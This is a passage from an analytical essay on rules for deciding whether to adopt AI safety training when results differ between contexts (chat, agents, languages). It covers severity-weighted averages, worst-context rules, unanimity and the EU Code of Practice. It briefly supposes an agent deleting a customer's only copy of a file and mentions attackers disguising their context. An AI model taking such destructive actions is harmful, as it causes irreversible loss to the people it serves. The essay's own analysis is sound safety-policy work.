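| Best average, deployment mix | Reject (−2.8) | Adopt (+2.6) |
| Weighted by severity, benchmark mix | Adopt if an agent's failure counts less than 9.2 times as much as one in chat | Adopt if it counts less than 92 times as much |
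| Weighted by severity, deployment mix | Adopt if it counts less than about 0.5 times as much | Adopt if it counts less than about 5.3 times as much |
| No context made worse | Reject | Reject |
| Best result in the worst context | Reject (lowest rate falls from 70% to 65%) | Adopt (lowest rate rises from 70% to 74%) |
| Limited loss, 2-point margin | Reject | Adopt |

The case for adopting the original training depends entirely on the benchmark's weights. Unless failures by agents are far more serious than failures in chat, the milder training does well by every rule except the one that forbids any loss.

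### How bad is a failure?

Let v be the number of times worse a failure by an agent is than a failure in chat. With the benchmark's weights, the severity-weighted average for the original training is

0.70 × 12 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.10 × (−10) × v = 9.2 − v

The verdict reverses once v exceeds 9.2. With the deployment weights, the result is 3.2 − 6v, which is negative when all failures count equally (v = 1). Under those weights, the developer could justify adopting the training only if a failure by an agent were less than about 53% as bad as one in chat.

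Somebody has to choose v. For their demonstration benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took a clinical severity scale from 0 to 3 and had experts help convert its levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. If the hypothetical developer used those weights and rated chat failures at level 1 and agent failures at level 3, v would be 10 and the benchmark average would be −0.8. If it rated agent failures at level 2 instead, v would be 4 and the average would be +5.2, so the decision to release the model would depend on a one-level difference in the severity rating.

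Expressing severity in money still requires judgement. Yu and colleagues estimate what a medium-sized platform could expect to pay each year for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of relevant requests, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to legal action, 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $13,600. In their high-severity case, with damages of $2.9 million, it is about $1.25 million. The estimate also includes only what the platform pays, so it leaves out violations that never lead to legal action, however much they cost the copyright owner.

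Severity weights can also be combined with the number of people affected. The resulting total helps show where an improvement would do the most good, but anyone choosing which model to use needs the harm per conversation. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm to teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, and the totals differ because the researchers assume that 59% of the conversations take place on GPT-5.6 Sol's platform and 3% on Claude Sonnet 5's. If we divide each total by the estimated number of conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol does better, at about 0.34 units of harm per conversation against 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5.

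### Improving the worst context

In the running example, the original training fails both the worst-context rule and the rule against making any context worse, but the two rules can conflict. In a second invented case, a change raises the safe rate from 60% to 70% in one context and lowers it from 95% to 90% in another. The change passes the worst-context rule because the lowest safe rate rises, but it fails the other rule because the second context gets worse.

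The worst-context rule favours the change because the lowest safe rate rises by 10 points. In the other context, however, the rate of unsafe responses doubles from 5% to 10%. The average improves as long as the first context makes up more than a third of use. If the two contexts are equally common, the change fails a severity-weighted average once failures in the second count more than twice as much as failures in the first. They might well count that much more if, for example, the first context were homework and the second were medicine doses.

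The worst-context rule would even accept a change that left both contexts at 61%, with the first gaining 1 point and the second losing 34. The rule protects whichever context is worst off at the time, which is often a good aim, but it allows any loss in other contexts until one of them becomes the worst.

### Using the training only where it helps

Averages are most useful when a decision has to apply to everyone. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003) gives the example of a cigarette tax that makes people smoke less. If the tax applies uniformly and the effect of smoking doesn't depend on how many people smoke, the average effect of smoking predicts whether lung cancer rates will fall, which Eells's classes can't do.

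A software developer often has more freedom than a government setting a tax. It could send chat to the trained version and leave agents on the untrained one. In the deployment mix, the average effect would be

0.20 × 12 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.60 × 0 = +3.2 points

This is 6 points better than using the training everywhere. It also satisfies the rule against making any context worse, although it fails the strict version of contextual unanimity because it doesn't help agents.

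The software will sometimes mistake one context for another. If 20% of agent cases receive the training by mistake, the average becomes

3.2 + 0.60 × 0.20 × (−10) = +2.0 points

Agents then lose 2 points on average, which just meets the limited-loss rule. The overall average stays positive until the software misroutes about 53% of agent cases. Misrouting matters more if failures by agents are worse than failures in chat. At a 20% error rate, the severity-weighted average turns negative once v exceeds about 2.7.

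Selective use works only if the software can tell the contexts apart before the model responds. The software can usually separate chat from agents easily by checking whether it has given the model tools. A developer choosing between Chen's rules for groups of agents also knows which model it is running. Language is fairly easy to detect, though people mix languages. But a conversation can begin as chat and become agentic when the user connects an email account, and the software would then have to switch versions partway through.

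Other contexts are much harder to recognise. In the study by Paraschou and colleagues, training against gender bias reduced accuracy on some questions whose accompanying passage didn't contain the answer. To exclude those questions, the software would have to judge whether the passage contains the answer, which the model was already getting wrong. Attackers also have a reason to disguise their context, which makes it harder to recognise.

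Even if the software identifies the context correctly, the training may help some requests in that context and harm others. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog on causal inference, distinguishes decisions based on the average effect among similar people from decisions based on the effect on one individual. A chat product could decide for each request by generating answers from both versions of the model and showing the safer one, but this requires running two models and a judge that might be wrong. This is less practical for agents, because an agent may have already sent an email before the second version runs.

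Separating the contexts doesn't repair the harm that the training does to agents. Hitchcock makes a similar point about the contraceptive pill, which can cause thrombosis directly but also protects against it by preventing pregnancy. A woman deciding whether to take the pill should consider its overall effect on her risk. But a manufacturer asked to make a safer pill can't reply that its pills already prevent thrombosis, because it might be able to remove the direct risk and keep the protection. According to Hitchcock, manufacturers have largely done so. Likewise, a good average may justify releasing the invented training, but it doesn't justify leaving the loss among agents unrepaired.

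### The case for unanimity

Attackers are a strong reason not to rely on averages, because they choose where to attack. Suppose an attacker's requests produce unsafe responses as often as anyone else's do in the same context. Before the invented training, the attacker does best in non-English chat, where 30% of responses are unsafe. Afterwards, the attacker does best with agents, where 35% are unsafe. The attacker can therefore succeed more often after the training, even though the share of unsafe responses on the benchmark falls from 22.5% to 14.3%.

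But this argument supports the worst-context rule, not unanimity. In the second invented case, an attacker's best success rate would fall from 40% to 30%, even though one context would become less safe. Using the original training selectively would lower the rate further, to 26%, but an attacker who could trick the software into treating agentic work as chat would raise it to 35%.

Uncertainty about the mix of contexts supports unanimity more directly. A developer that sells to thousands of companies can't know how each will use the model next year, but a change that does no harm in any context can't do harm on average, unless it alters the mix. However, the developer may need only a rough estimate of the mix. If it was confident that agents made up between 10% and 20% of use, well below the roughly 44% at which the original training's average effect turns negative, it could rely on the average.

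Some harms can't be offset by benefits elsewhere. If an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a file, better answers to other people's chat questions don't help that customer. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which a model predicts people's opinions. In one group 80% favour an option, in another group of the same size 20% do, and the model swaps the two figures. Its overall prediction of 50% is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points, and neither group has reason to accept the error about the other as compensation.

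This objection is weaker when the same people use the system in every context. A customer who uses both chat and agents gets both the gains and the losses, and might reasonably accept the trade-off. The objection is strongest when different contexts have different users, as is often the case with languages, and the people who lose haven't agreed to the change.

### The case against unanimity

The most obvious problem with requiring an intervention to help in every context is that a loss in even a trivial context is enough to reject it. For example, a training method might raise the rate of safe responses by 12 percentage points for every kind of request except one, which makes up one in 100,000 requests and for which the rate falls by 1 point. Over ten million requests, the method would produce about 1.2 million more safe responses to the common kinds and one fewer to the rare kind. Rejecting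 it would be absurd unless that one failure could be catastrophic.

Whether an intervention passes the veto also depends on who defines the contexts. If the developer treated all users of the benchmark as a single context, the original training would raise the safe rate by 8.2 points and pass. A critic could probably make almost any training fail by dividing its users finely enough. The rule therefore means little unless someone fixes the list of contexts before seeing the results.

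Even with a fixed list of contexts, a developer may be unable to gather the evidence, because confirming a modest benefit in each of ten contexts can take twenty times as many test items as confirming it on average. While the developer waited for this evidence, people would go without the protection. If real use matched the benchmark's mix of contexts, withholding the hypothetical training would lead to 82 more unsafe responses per thousand.

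A rule against making any context worse also favours whichever version came first. Suppose the trained model were already on sale and the developer wanted to return to the untrained one. The change would lower English chat by 12 points, so the rule would forbid it. Two companies with the same customers and the same test results would therefore have to keep different models if one had started with the untrained model and the other with the trained one. Comparing the models by their averages or by their worst contexts favours the same model whichever came first. The order in which a developer happened to build two versions isn't a good reason to be more careful about introducing harm than about leaving it in place, though there may be other good reasons.

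A limit on losses is a better general requirement than unanimity. It prevents a small loss in a minor context from blocking a large benefit, but it rules out the 10-point loss among agents. The developer should decide in advance which contexts to test and how much loss to allow in each, with little or no loss allowed where failures are irreversible or attackers can choose the context. The developer should also measure losses from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, five successive changes that each lower the result among agents by 2 points would all pass, even though together they lower it by 10.

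### What the European Code asks for

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later.

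The safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories must assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds each identified risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin. A developer therefore can't offset an unacceptable biological risk with an excellent result on cyberattacks.

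This veto applies to each kind of risk, not to each context in which people use the model. The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every risk, which resembles the severity-weighted average. The Code's test also concerns the risk that remains, while contextual unanimity concerns the change that an intervention makes, so the two can give different results. If the invented developer accepted any model with a safe rate of at least 60% in every context, the trained and untrained versions would both pass, although the training lowers the safe rate for agents. Both would fail if the minimum were 75%, although the training raises the safe rate in chat.

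Several of the Code's requirements would still help to expose a harmful context. Developers must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including equivalent scaffolds or tools. Their safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, and the safety margin must allow for people getting round the safeguards. Yu and colleagues recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a margin, as engineers do. The Code also asks developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. For the milder training, if all failures are weighted equally, one such condition would be agents making up more than about 89% of use.

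The closest thing in the Code to the limited-loss rule is its test for whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Passing this test exempts a developer from some duties, such as arranging independent external evaluations. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant benchmark of dangerous capabilities, so a lower average is not enough. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, which makes it harder for small losses to build up over a series of models.

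The Code leaves the main decision rule to the developers. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risks into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic has since replaced the version listed there. Developers have to justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office, but two developers could choose different criteria and reach opposite decisions from the same test results.
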